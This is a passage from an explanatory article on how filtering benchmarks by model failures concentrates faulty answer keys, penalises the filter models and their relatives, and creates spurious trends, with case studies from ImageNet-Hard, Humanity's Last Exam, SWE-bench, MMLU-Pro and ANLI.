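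The curve was less accurate on new images. It predicted that 46% of the ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 classifiers failed would have wrong labels, but 67% did. It also underestimated enrichment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, but about half of the 13 to 36 images left by the strictest screens were mislabeled. Guo suggests that CIFAR-10 has few correctly labeled images that can defeat a good classifier, while ImageNet has many, such as crowded scenes and closely related dog breeds. The curve's general shape may carry over to other datasets, but its constants evidently depend on how many difficult, correctly labeled items the pool contains.

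The strength of the filter matters for the same reason. Of the mistakes made by AlexNet, the weakest of the 66 classifiers, 18% involved a wrong label, compared with 42% for the most accurate classifier. Guo notes that this largely restates the curve, since a better model makes fewer mistakes and so fewer images pass the filter. But a builder who uses one strong model today may get a set as contaminated as older builders got from several weak ones.

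Guo has packaged these measurements as ScreenAudit, a tool for dataset builders that is due for release later. It reports how many of the images that survive a screen on ImageNet have wrong labels. If a builder has only f and a rough value for π, it returns the curve's prediction, plus or minus four points. That range comes from tests on ImageNet images, so a builder working with other data would first need to check a sample of the surviving items by hand.

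Checking the answer keys can also make a set of failed questions usable. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabelings confirmed as showing only the labeled object. The 36 reserved classifiers averaged 22% accuracy on the full screened set and 44% on the confirmed images, compared with 79% on all validation images. The confirmed images were still hard, but about half of the apparent errors on the full screened set came from wrong labels.

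### Corrected scores and rankings on ImageNet-Hard

Applying a benchmark's published rule to ImageNet doesn't show how good the benchmark itself is, because its builders may have used other images and cleaned the result. ImageNet-Hard's builders, for example, removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty. Guo could check the labels directly for about half of the benchmark, because those images came from ImageNet's validation set. Of the 5,464 that had a clear annotation, 32% had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers.

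The other half includes sketches and household photographs, for which no relabeling exists. One annotator, who did not see any model's output, found wrong labels on 41% of the 143 images they could judge. This estimate is less certain because the annotator could not judge another 57 images and missed 29% of the wrong labels on test images with known answers.

How much the errors lower a model's score depends on how they are corrected. Adding the right answers while still accepting the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only objects that were in the image, and dropping images that showed no ImageNet class, raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%. The second gain is small because the model had also received credit for matching wrong labels. This correction changed 26% of the model's errors to successes and 13% of its successes to errors. Because the model had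 more successes than errors, the two changes nearly cancelled out.

Rankings changed little under the stricter correction. The old and new orderings of the 103 models had a Kendall's τ of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. Most models lose points on the same bad labels, so enrichment can distort reported ability while leaving comparisons between models mostly intact.

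Comparisons between types of model may be less stable. On the original benchmark, 22 models that match images to text scored 3.7 points below the score predicted from their ordinary ImageNet accuracy. After correction, they scored 2.1 points above it. But part of that correction relied on AI judges, and on the half that people relabeled, the same models still scored below the prediction.

### Two benchmarks without enrichment

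ImageNet-A is a counterexample. Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images they could decide (confidence interval 5% to 16%), which is no higher than the rate in ImageNet itself. But they marked 60 of the 200 images as unclear. The rate across all 200 would be 7% if the labels on those 60 were all right, and 37% if they were all wrong.

One reason is that ImageNet-A's rule, with its 200 allowed categories, selects for errors less strongly than its low survival rate suggests. When Guo applied the rule to the validation images in those categories, 2.3% survived, and the curve predicted that 60% of them would have wrong labels. The measured share was 24%, up from 6.5% before screening. With all 1,000 categories allowed, three times as many images survived, and the wrong share was about the same, at 28%. The restriction stops the classifier from choosing any of the other 800 categories,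 which apparently removes correctly and wrongly labeled images from the failed set at similar rates. In the formula, c and f both shrink, and θ hardly changes.

The rule still nearly quadrupled the share of wrong labels in that experiment, so it can't fully explain why the published benchmark came out clean. After the screen, people selected clear pictures of single objects, which may explain the rest.

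A comparison of two question-answering datasets also suggests that human review can offset enrichment. VQA v2 contains questions about photographs, each with answers from ten people. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. Official answers were disputed for 19% of all the questions and 66% of those that all six models failed. AdVQA also contains questions about photographs, but its writers were trying to fool a model. Guo expected more disagreement in AdVQA, but on a nearly identical measure, annotators disagreed on 10.5% of its questions, compared with 19.2% of VQA v2's.

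AdVQA's builders had kept a question only if at least two people judged that it could be answered from the image. Guo proposed this review as the explanation after seeing the result, and the two datasets also differ in their images and question writers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of review. It does show that a benchmark built from model failures need not have worse answers than an ordinary one.

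### Faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers have more trouble with questions that only a specialist can answer. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 of them, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check them all in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several leading models tried each question eight times, and an internal team made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams then proposed repairs for the others, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The last 689 remained uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them.

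Not all of the 1,143 HLE questions had wrong answer keys, because the reviewers also corrected faulty rationales, the worked solutions that accompany the answers. A bad rationale doesn't affect a model's score, since graders compare only the final answer with the key. Among the questions that failed the first check, most problem statements and about half of the answers were valid, but invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones.

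Zhai and colleagues separately scored the text questions whose problem or answer they had changed. On these, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 7.9% to 47.5%. Across all text questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, a gain of 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions implies that about a quarter of the text questions had a revised problem or answer. That estimate leaves out any errors among the uncertain questions.

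The repair process could have exaggerated the gains. Models produced some candidate repairs, and reviewers rechecked questions where strong models' answers consistently differed from the key. Although experts made the final choice, this procedure is better at finding errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in a set of HLE physics problems they prepared for a different experiment. After setting aside questions that had images, were multiple-choice or needed only recall, they closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. They also dropped some questions for other faults. For example, one about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles, and the key used ten million, though one million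 is equally standard.

Neither review can show how many of HLE's errors came from filtering, because neither examined the questions that models solved during construction. Experts may make more mistakes when they write very hard questions. If so, the pool already had a high error rate before filtering, and filtering would have raised it further.

### Errors on nearly solved benchmarks

A list of a model's mistakes is a failure-screened set even if nobody filtered the benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

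Researchers found faults in 30 of 300 questions sampled from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. This tenth of the sample caused 77% of the models' errors. One question gives the number of bags of cookies as 14 and then asks how many bags there are, but the official answer is 2. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, faulty questions caused 48% of the errors.

Some benchmarks did not show this pattern. Only 2 of 270 high-school math questions from MMLU were faulty, and they accounted for 5% of the errors. In a set of pronoun puzzles, the models still failed enough sound questions that faulty ones caused just 10% of the errors. As in the worked example, the share of errors that come from faulty questions depends on how many of them the benchmark contains and how often the models fail its sound questions.

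Some developers have retired these benchmarks because scores were high and they assumed the remaining errors came mostly from faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues found that this assumption was often true but could hide real failures. After the cleanup, most models still misread a sentence in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, taking "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee.

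### Coding tasks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real bug fixes in open-source software. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024 after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

Many of the remaining failed tasks were flawed, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so correct programs that didn't use that name failed immediately.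 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the last 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 found difficult. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. A model passing a task also does not prove that the task is sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which suggests that it had learned the required change from its training data.

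OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit behind this estimate began with an automated check of the instructions, tests and model attempts for signs of a flawed task. Some of the faults it found make tasks too easy. Human reviewers named weak tests, which can accept an incomplete fix, as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

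Tests that are too lenient are less likely to remain after a failure screen, because models tend to pass the affected tasks. The screened set therefore over-represents tests that are too strict. Someone who audits only the failures will find the same imbalance and may conclude that benchmark errors always make models look worse than they are.

### Audits that review only failures

Experts can check a benchmark faster if they look only at the questions a model failed. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for part of *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led study of why leading models scored poorly on physics benchmarks when physicists found them highly capable in practice. Faculty members and graduate researchers sorted the apparent errors into mistakes by the model, faults in the question or reference answer, and correct answers that the grading system had rejected.

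For four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. Of these 250 questions, the model had genuinely got only 12 wrong. Another 143 were faulty or had a faulty reference answer, and the other 95 had been graded incorrectly. One faulty question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives no distance or speed. In one grading error, on a rope-tension problem, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

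These judgments are somewhat uncertain. The reviewers could see the model's response and a preliminary AI review, and either might have influenced them. When two people independently reviewed the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third person made the final decision. But a moderate number of misjudgments would not change the finding that most of the apparent failures were not the model's fault.

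The corrected scores are harder to interpret. Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions they found and retested the models on the rest. They had not reviewed the 252 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right at least once, so any faulty ones among those stayed in the test.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, 20 are faulty. A model passes 60 of the 80 sound questions and 5 of the faulty ones, perhaps because it gives the same wrong answer as the key.

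| Method | Questions counted | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Full audit | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Audit of failures only | 85 | 65 | 76.5% |

The full audit removes all 20 faulty questions. The failures-only audit removes the 15 that the model failed and keeps the 5 that it passed, so the corrected score is 1.5 points too high. The excess is small here because the model passed few faulty questions, and it would be zero if the model had passed every sound question.

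This calculation reuses the model's original answers. If the model answers the remaining 85 questions again, as in the physics study, the 5 faulty ones raise its score above 75% only if it matches their keys more than 75% of the time. That could happen if its answers reflect the same misconception as the keys, or if it memorized the questions in training. If it first matched the keys by chance, the faulty questions will lower the new score. Leaving them in could therefore bias the corrected physics scores in either direction.

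Giving the model more attempts makes this kind of audit less complete. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each question in PHYBench and HLE's physics set, but only one on the other two benchmarks, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. Reviewers saw a question only if every attempt was marked wrong. If a model matches a faulty key on one attempt in five, it has a 67% chance of matching it at least once in five attempts, which would keep the question out of review.

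A full review of another benchmark shows that a model can pass many faulty questions. Ansari and colleagues checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and found faults in 30. GPT-5.6-Sol had passed 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts. Even if all 14 questions it never passed were faulty, it must have passed at least 16 faulty ones, so an audit of its failures alone would have missed more than half of the faulty questions. Many of the faults were missing assumptions that a model could guess, so such an audit may miss a smaller proportion on benchmarks where the usual fault is a wrong answer in the key.

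The main conclusion of the physics study does not depend on the shortcut. Experts repaired nearly all the faulty CMT-Benchmark questions instead of removing them, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87%. They also reviewed 56 of the 70 research-level challenges in CritPt, regardless of how the model had done on them. The model scored 83% on those 56 before any repairs, compared with a published 32% on all 70. CritPt's official answers are not public, so the reviewers derived their own. Most of the gap between the two scores must come from differences in answers, grading and the choice of challenges.

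The failures-only audits could also favor GPT-5.6-Sol over other models. Reviewers removed faulty questions that it had failed, but not faulty questions that it had passed and other models had failed. If this gave it a large advantage, its score should have risen the most after the audit. The average scores over four attempts give mixed evidence of this.

| Model | HLE physics, before → after | Gain | UGPhysics, before → after | Gain |
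|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.28% → 78.66% | 31.38 | 83.00% → 92.07% | 9.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.03% → 75.65% | 28.62 | 78.25% → 87.80% | 9.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.97% → 64.87% | 23.90 | 86.50% → 90.85% | 4.35 |

GPT-5.6-Sol gained the most on HLE physics, as one would expect if the audit favored it, but Claude Fable 5 gained half a point more on UGPhysics, a difference of less than one of the 82 remaining questions. Gemini's smaller gains could have other causes, since it worked without tools on HLE physics while the other two had them, and it had the least room to improve on UGPhysics, where it started with the highest score. These results are consistent with the audit giving GPT-5.6-Sol a modest advantage or none.

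## How filtering penalises the models that did the filtering

An audit that checks only a model's failures can inflate that model's score, because it removes faulty questions the model got wrong. A failure screen instead lowers the filter model's score, because it keeps the questions that model got wrong. Some of these questions are hard for every model. Others expose a weakness that only the filter model has, and they make up a much larger share of the kept set than of the pool.

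Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both fail the same 200 questions, and each also fails 100 that the other solves. If a builder filters with A and keeps only the 300 questions it failed, the 100 that B solves rise from 10% of the pool to a third of the kept set. B then scores 33%, while A's original answers score zero. A third model with the same overall accuracy that fails the 200 shared questions and half of the other 100 would score 17%. Filtering with B instead would give A 33% and B zero.

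Something similar happened in ANLI, an inference test whose writers tried to fool a live model. Nie and colleagues used BERT as the filter model in the first round of collection and RoBERTa models in the next two. The table compares a BERT and a RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI, two ordinary inference datasets. Guessing would score about 33% on each ANLI round.

| Test | Filter model | BERT | RoBERTa |
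|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MNLI | None | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| ANLI round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ANLI round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa beats BERT on both ordinary tests but scores lower on the rounds that RoBERTa models filtered. The gap in round 2 could be sampling error, since the test has only 1,000 questions, but the gap in round 3 is too large for that. The RoBERTa models that did the filtering were different from the one in the table. They had extra training data and scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds. They scored above zero because each of these rounds used several copies of the model, according to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020). Since the scores were still well below chance, Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses of this whole class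 of models rather than quirks of one copy.

### The own-vote identity

Members of a panel also pay an own-vote penalty. Justin Li derives its size in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*.

Take a panel that keeps a question if fewer than a set number of its members solve it. Pick one member, m, and imagine that an outside model, u, takes its seat. The other members vote as before, so the count of correct answers changes by at most one. The swap can change a question's fate only if the other members are exactly at the threshold, where one more correct answer removes the question, and m and u disagree on it. There are two kinds of such questions:

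- *e* questions stay only when m votes. On these, m was wrong and u was right.
- *l* questions stay only when u votes. On these, m was right and u was wrong.

Let N be the number of questions the panel keeps when m votes, and s the share that m solves of the questions it keeps when u votes. The set kept with u has N − e + l questions, and m solves s × (N − e + l) of them. Putting m back in its seat removes l questions that m solved and adds e that it failed, so m now solves s × (N − e + l) − l of N questions. Subtracting this new score from s gives

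own-vote penalty = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) / N

Neither term can be negative, so m's vote can never raise its score, whatever the panel, the threshold or the pool.

Suppose the panel keeps 100 questions when u votes, and m solves 30 of them. Putting m back adds 5 questions that m failed and removes 5 that it solved. The kept set still has 100 questions, but m now solves 25 of them, so its score drops from 30% to 25%. The formula gives the same 5-point drop: (5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.7) / 100.

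Filtering can penalise m even when m has no real weakness. It removes borderline questions that m solves by a lucky guess, so m gets no credit for them, but it keeps questions that m would normally solve and happens to get wrong, which lower its score. The extreme case is a single filter model, because its answers alone determine which questions stay.

The proof covers only the outputs used in the vote. For a new run, a different prompt or another model, the change in score depends on how many of the questions that enter and leave it solves. Suppose a relative of m also solves 30 of the 100 questions kept with u. If it solves 4 of the 5 that leave and 1 of the 5 that enter, its score falls from 30% to 27%. A model that solves more of the questions that enter than of those that leave would gain.

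The scores for Humanity's Last Exam came from new outputs. Its builders rejected questions that leading models could answer, yet the models they tested at release scored from 2.7% (GPT-4o) to 13.4% (o3-mini). *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) attributes the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers. It calls the low scores "partially by design" and cautions that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

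### How large the penalty is

Li measured the penalty by simulating panels from archived results for 124 models on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench and 75 on MMLU. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and applied the majority rules used to build BigCodeBench-Hard and MMLU-Pro. Replacing any panel member changes which items are kept, so Li compared a member's score when an outside model replaced it with its score when the same outside model replaced a different member.

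A member of an eight-model panel lost 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. In the largest panels, the loss was 0.39 points on BigCodeBench (96 members) and 1.03 on MMLU (64 members).

On BigCodeBench, doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty. We would expect this if tasks range evenly from those no member solves to those every member solves, because the chance that the other members are exactly at the threshold is then inversely proportional to panel size. The penalty fell more slowly on MMLU, where the product of penalty and panel size rose from 39 with 4 members to 66 with 32 or 64.

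Li replaced a member together with any other panel members from its line, meaning models whose names show a common origin such as Llama or Qwen. This increased the MMLU penalty by 0.25 to 1.26 points, depending on panel size. Larger panels reduced this extra penalty less than they reduced the member's own penalty, because a larger random panel also contains more models from one line. On BigCodeBench, the extra penalty was at most 0.25 points.

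BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, so Li could also test answers that had not been used as votes. The Complete format gives a detailed description inside the code, and the Instruct format gives a shorter request in plain language. Li used the Complete answers from eight-model panels as votes, then scored the panel members on their Instruct answers. Panel members lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used as votes. Scores for models outside the panel barely changed, so nearly all of the 1.24-point loss came from being on the panel.

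For panels of 4 to 64 models, 31% to 34% of the penalty carried over from one format to the other, in both directions. About a third of the penalty therefore comes from weaknesses that persist when the prompt changes. The rest could be luck or difficulties specific to one format, which Li could not separate without repeated runs in the same format. Rerunning the panel members before publishing their scores will remove the part due to luck, but they will still be at some disadvantage.

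### Models related to a filter model

Models with a common origin tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed answers from two multiple-choice leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard (13% if they had picked at random) and 60% of the time on the smaller one (33% at random). On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement and sharing a base architecture added about 8, after adjusting for the models' accuracy.

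Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same wrong answer, whereas a failure screen depends only on whether they are wrong, so the result is indirect evidence about filtering. They also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when the models came from different developers. If strong models also tend to fail the same questions, filtering with one of them will lower its competitors' scores too. This makes the test harder but reduces the filter model's relative disadvantage.

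Li directly tested the effect on relatives of the models that voted. For each of seven lines of models, Li formed concentrated panels of eight models, four of them from that line, and comparison panels that kept one of the four and replaced the other three with similarly capable models from other lines. Li then scored models from the line that had never voted, using the prompt format that had not been used for voting. These models scored 0.66 points lower on the questions kept by the concentrated panels (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80), relative to similar models from lines that the change did not affect. Li detected the effect in six of the seven lines, with sizes from 0.33 to just under 1 point.

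A loss of two-thirds of a point is small next to the four points a panel member loses on its own voting outputs, but it can decide the order of two closely matched models. Half of the panel came from one model line, which happens in practice.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, show that such close rankings are fragile. They looked for questions that favor some model families over others of equal estimated ability, then rescored models on the half of each benchmark where these differences were smallest. So that no model was scored on questions it had helped select, they chose the questions using models from half of the developers and scored models from the other half.

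Zheng and Yang tested subsets of benchmark questions that leaned toward those one model family was strong or weak on. On four of five benchmarks, these subsets reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had started within one percentage point of each other. Random subsets of the same length, matched on topic and difficulty, reversed only 11% to 25%. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected questions reversed no more pairs than random ones did. The overall rankings hardly changed, and no family gained consistently. Zheng and Yang did not select questions by whether models failed them, so their result doesn't measure the filter penalty, but it does show that favouring one family's strong or weak questions can reverse a lead of less than a point.

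In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) made 23 kinds of reasoning task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on each. They warn that comparing these two models with others may be unfair, but expect the problem to go away with newer versions of the models. Li's results on related models suggest that newer versions could inherit part of the disadvantage, though probably a small part.

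A filter model can also influence which difficulties the builders add. One of the Gemini models solved long true-or-false expressions by writing Python code, so Kazemi and colleagues replaced some of the terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." If that model had not used code, they might have stopped earlier and published a task that was too easy for models that do. The tuning evidently did not ruin the Gemini models' standing, since the one that specialized in reasoning scored 20.2% on the finished benchmark, second to o3-mini's 44.8%.

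### MMLU-Pro and the Llama-2 line

This effect can be tested on a published benchmark, MMLU-Pro, because four of the eight models on the panel that filtered its questions were versions of Llama 2. Nobody has published the panel's votes, so Li matched question texts and found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 original questions were still in MMLU-Pro. Some of the others were removed by the panel and some by the experts who reviewed the questions later, but the published data do not show which.

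Archived MMLU results exist for five of the eight filter models. Li compared each with outside models of similar overall accuracy and measured how much further behind them it fell on the kept questions. The average shortfall was 1.68 points (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). Li then repeated the calculation for all 53,130 groups of five that could be drawn from a pool of outside models in the same accuracy range. No group had a shortfall that large.

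The effect varied widely between models. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B each lost about 1. Yi-6B gained 1.06, which is possible because the archived answers were not the ones used in the filtering. The evidence is weaker for the final form of MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Six filter models had an average shortfall of 1.57 points on it, but 14% of comparison groups did at least as badly.

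Li then tested whether models ranked differently on the kept questions. Of the 2,775 pairs among the 5 filter models and 70 models not derived from them, 261 switched order between the full set and the kept questions. Random subsets with the same number of questions per subject switched 16 to 39 pairs. But none of the 261 pairs had a statistically significant difference on both sets after correcting for the number of pairs.

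Most of these changes involved models that scored close to chance. The weakest 31 of the 70 outside models scored between 24% and 27% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%. When scores are that close, a few answers can change the order. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets.

The kept questions are harder than random ones, so Li also drew subsets matched to them on subject, estimated difficulty and the letter of the correct option. The letter matters because a weak model may favor one letter, and its score then depends on how often that letter is correct.

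| Pair | Pairs compared | Changed order | Range in matched subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outside models | 1,191 | 113 | 46–63 |
| Two outside models, both at 30% or more | 241 | 3 | 1–5 |
| Filter model and outside model | 350 | 28 | 0–4 |
| Llama-2-7b descendant and outside model | 770 | 315 | 34–44 |

The last row concerns descendants, which are models that other developers built from a filter model, usually by further training. None of them was used in the filtering, yet the order changed in 41% of the comparisons between a Llama-2-7b descendant and an outside model. When Li added 79 descendants of the filter models to the full comparison, 36 reversals were large enough to count as established. In every one, the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

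One would expect this pattern if a panel with four Llama 2 votes kept questions that are especially hard for Llama 2 models. It is not proof, because the experts' review also shaped the kept set, and the matched subsets were still up to about 2 points easier than the real one. Models near chance that had no connection to the panel also changed order more often than the matching predicts, so something besides difficulty, answer letters and family must affect the order.

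### Benchmarks with no established reversal

Li found no established reversals in the order of models on three benchmarks of selected coding tasks. The order differed for 4 of 276 pairs of models between SWE-bench Lite and the full SWE-bench, for 2 of 276 between SWE-bench Verified and the larger set that its reviewers had checked, and for 935 of 11,628 between BigCodeBench-Hard and the full BigCodeBench. All three counts are within the range for random subsets of the same size.

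Only BigCodeBench-Hard used model results to select tasks. SWE-bench Lite contains tasks chosen by scope, and SWE-bench Verified contains tasks chosen through human review, so these two benchmarks provide little evidence on whether filtering penalises the models used for it. BigCodeBench-Hard is more relevant, but with only 148 tasks and more than 11,000 pairs of models to compare, Li's test could detect only large reversals. Smaller reversals may exist, particularly between models whose scores differ by a point or two.

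### Earlier experiments with single filter models

Phang and colleagues ran the first broad test of this problem in 2021, using older models and one filter model at a time. They used 18 models as AFLite filters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa. They filtered SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, then scored all 18 models on every filtered version and compared the rankings.

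Stronger filter models produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% on the version filtered with the strongest DeBERTa model. The rankings also depended on the filter model. Strong filters scrambled them on SNLI and MNLI, but better models still tended to rank higher on the two commonsense tests.

Models did particularly badly when they and the filter came from the same pretrained model. Nearly all of them fell several places from their rank on the full dataset, and none rose. Phang and colleagues trained the filter and the scored model separately from the same starting point, so these losses aren't an example of the own-vote identity. They are closer to what Li later found for related models, but much larger, as expected when one model does all the filtering.

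Stronger filters also left items whose labels were more disputed. Five people had labeled each item in SNLI and MNLI. Their average agreement was about 88% on the full datasets, about 90% on the items that AFLite removed in its first round, and 73% on the items that survived the strongest filter. The rankings therefore depended on the items where people disagreed most.

The same researchers also tested their models on ANLI. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-large, the type of model that had filtered those rounds, scored well below chance. The researchers were cautious about this result because they had only two filter models to examine across ANLI and AdversarialQA, the other live-collected dataset they tested.

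### Whether these test sets can serve as benchmarks

Phang and colleagues recommended testing many kinds of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the filter model's own score. They did not conclude that builders should abandon adversarial test sets. They also offered a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. A strong filter leaves mostly questions that every model has to guess at, so some reordering is noise.

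Samuel Bowman, one of the co-authors, was more critical in a later talk. He uses the term "ranking artifacts" for predictable patterns in a ranking that have nothing to do with ability. In his view, a test made entirely of one system's failures will always produce them, because that system scores zero and similar systems score low. Bowman still recommends the method for collecting training data, for finding out what models get wrong and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

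*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes a harmful incentive that filtering creates. A new model can top a filtered test's leaderboard by making different errors from the filter model's, even if it makes just as many, because the test leaves out the questions that only the new model would get wrong. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the filter model's training data, so that the two models have fewer mistakes in common.

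Li's results support part of each position. Noise near chance explains much of the reordering on MMLU-Pro's questions, since pairs of outside models that were clearly above guessing changed places no more often than in random subsets. But noise should move models up as often as down, so it can't explain two one-sided results, which are ranking artifacts in Bowman's sense. The Llama-2 descendants were the ones that fell in all 36 established reversals, and no model in the 2021 experiments rose when its own base model did the filtering.

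The size of the penalty depends on the filter. With one filter model, the artifact can be as large as that model's entire score. With a varied panel of 96 models, the own-vote penalty on BigCodeBench was under half a point, and it is hard to call a penalty that small unfixable. Bowman's argument was about tests built from a single system's failures, which Li did not study. Li also drew panels at random from archived models, whereas benchmark builders choose theirs, so the exact penalties may not apply to a particular benchmark.

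Li's comparisons between models don't address Bowman's other objection, which is about absolute scores. Even a competent human reader would score zero on a test made only of items that person got wrong or answered debatably, and that score wouldn't measure how well the person reads. Bowman worries that researchers will cite low scores on such tests as proof that models lack a skill, which he calls underclaiming.

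A larger panel would not solve this. Bowman and Dahl note that filtering can remove every example of a skill the filter model has mastered, even if the task depends on that skill. A majority rule does the same to skills most of the panel has mastered. A new model could lack one of those skills and lose no points.

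## False trade-offs and trends on questions chosen for difficulty

A question can be hard because it needs an obscure fact, ten steps of calculation, or a moderate amount of both. Difficulty is therefore a common effect of several demands, and keeping only hard questions conditions on it. This can make unrelated demands look like alternatives, even when every answer key is correct and no model has a special weakness.

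Suppose each question in a large pool has a knowledge demand and a reasoning demand, which are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10. A question's difficulty is the sum of the two. A dataset builder keeps only the questions with a difficulty of at least 15. On a square plot of the two demands, these questions fill a triangle in the top corner with an area of 12.5 out of 100, so 12.5% of the pool remains.

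A question with a reasoning demand of 10 stays in the set if its knowledge demand is at least 5, but a question with a reasoning demand of 6 needs a knowledge demand of at least 9. At a reasoning demand of r, the kept knowledge demands are spread evenly from 15 − r to 10. Their average is 12.5 − r/2, which falls by half a point for each extra point of reasoning demand. Both demands have the same variance in the kept set, so this slope is also the correlation, −0.5. A cutoff of 18 would keep only 2% of the pool but give the same correlation, because the kept region would be a smaller triangle of the same shape.

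Other selection rules give different results.

| Rule for keeping a question | Share of pool kept | Correlation between demands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0 |
| Keep with probability (knowledge + reasoning) / 20 | 50% | −0.09 |
| Keep if the sum is at least 15 | 12.5% | −0.50 |
| Keep if the sum is between 15 and 16 | 4.5% | −0.98 |
| Keep with probability (knowledge × reasoning) / 100 | 25% | 0 |

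The narrow band has the strongest effect. A builder might choose a narrow band to get questions of nearly equal difficulty, but then a question that demands more of one thing must demand less of the other. The last row has no false correlation because the demands multiply.

The same selection can reverse a trend in a model's scores. Suppose a model's accuracy starts at 100% and falls by 4 percentage points for each point of knowledge demand and by 1 for each point of reasoning demand. In the full pool, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point for each extra point of reasoning demand. Among questions whose two demands sum to at least 15, it rises by 1 instead. In this group, each extra point of reasoning demand comes with half a point less knowledge demand, which adds 2 percentage points of accuracy and outweighs the 1 lost to reasoning. A researcher could conclude that the model does better when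 a question needs more reasoning. If knowledge demand had been measured, adding it to the regression would correct the mistake.

### Item response theory

Researchers usually infer difficulty from models' answers instead of measuring demands. Many use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

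P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

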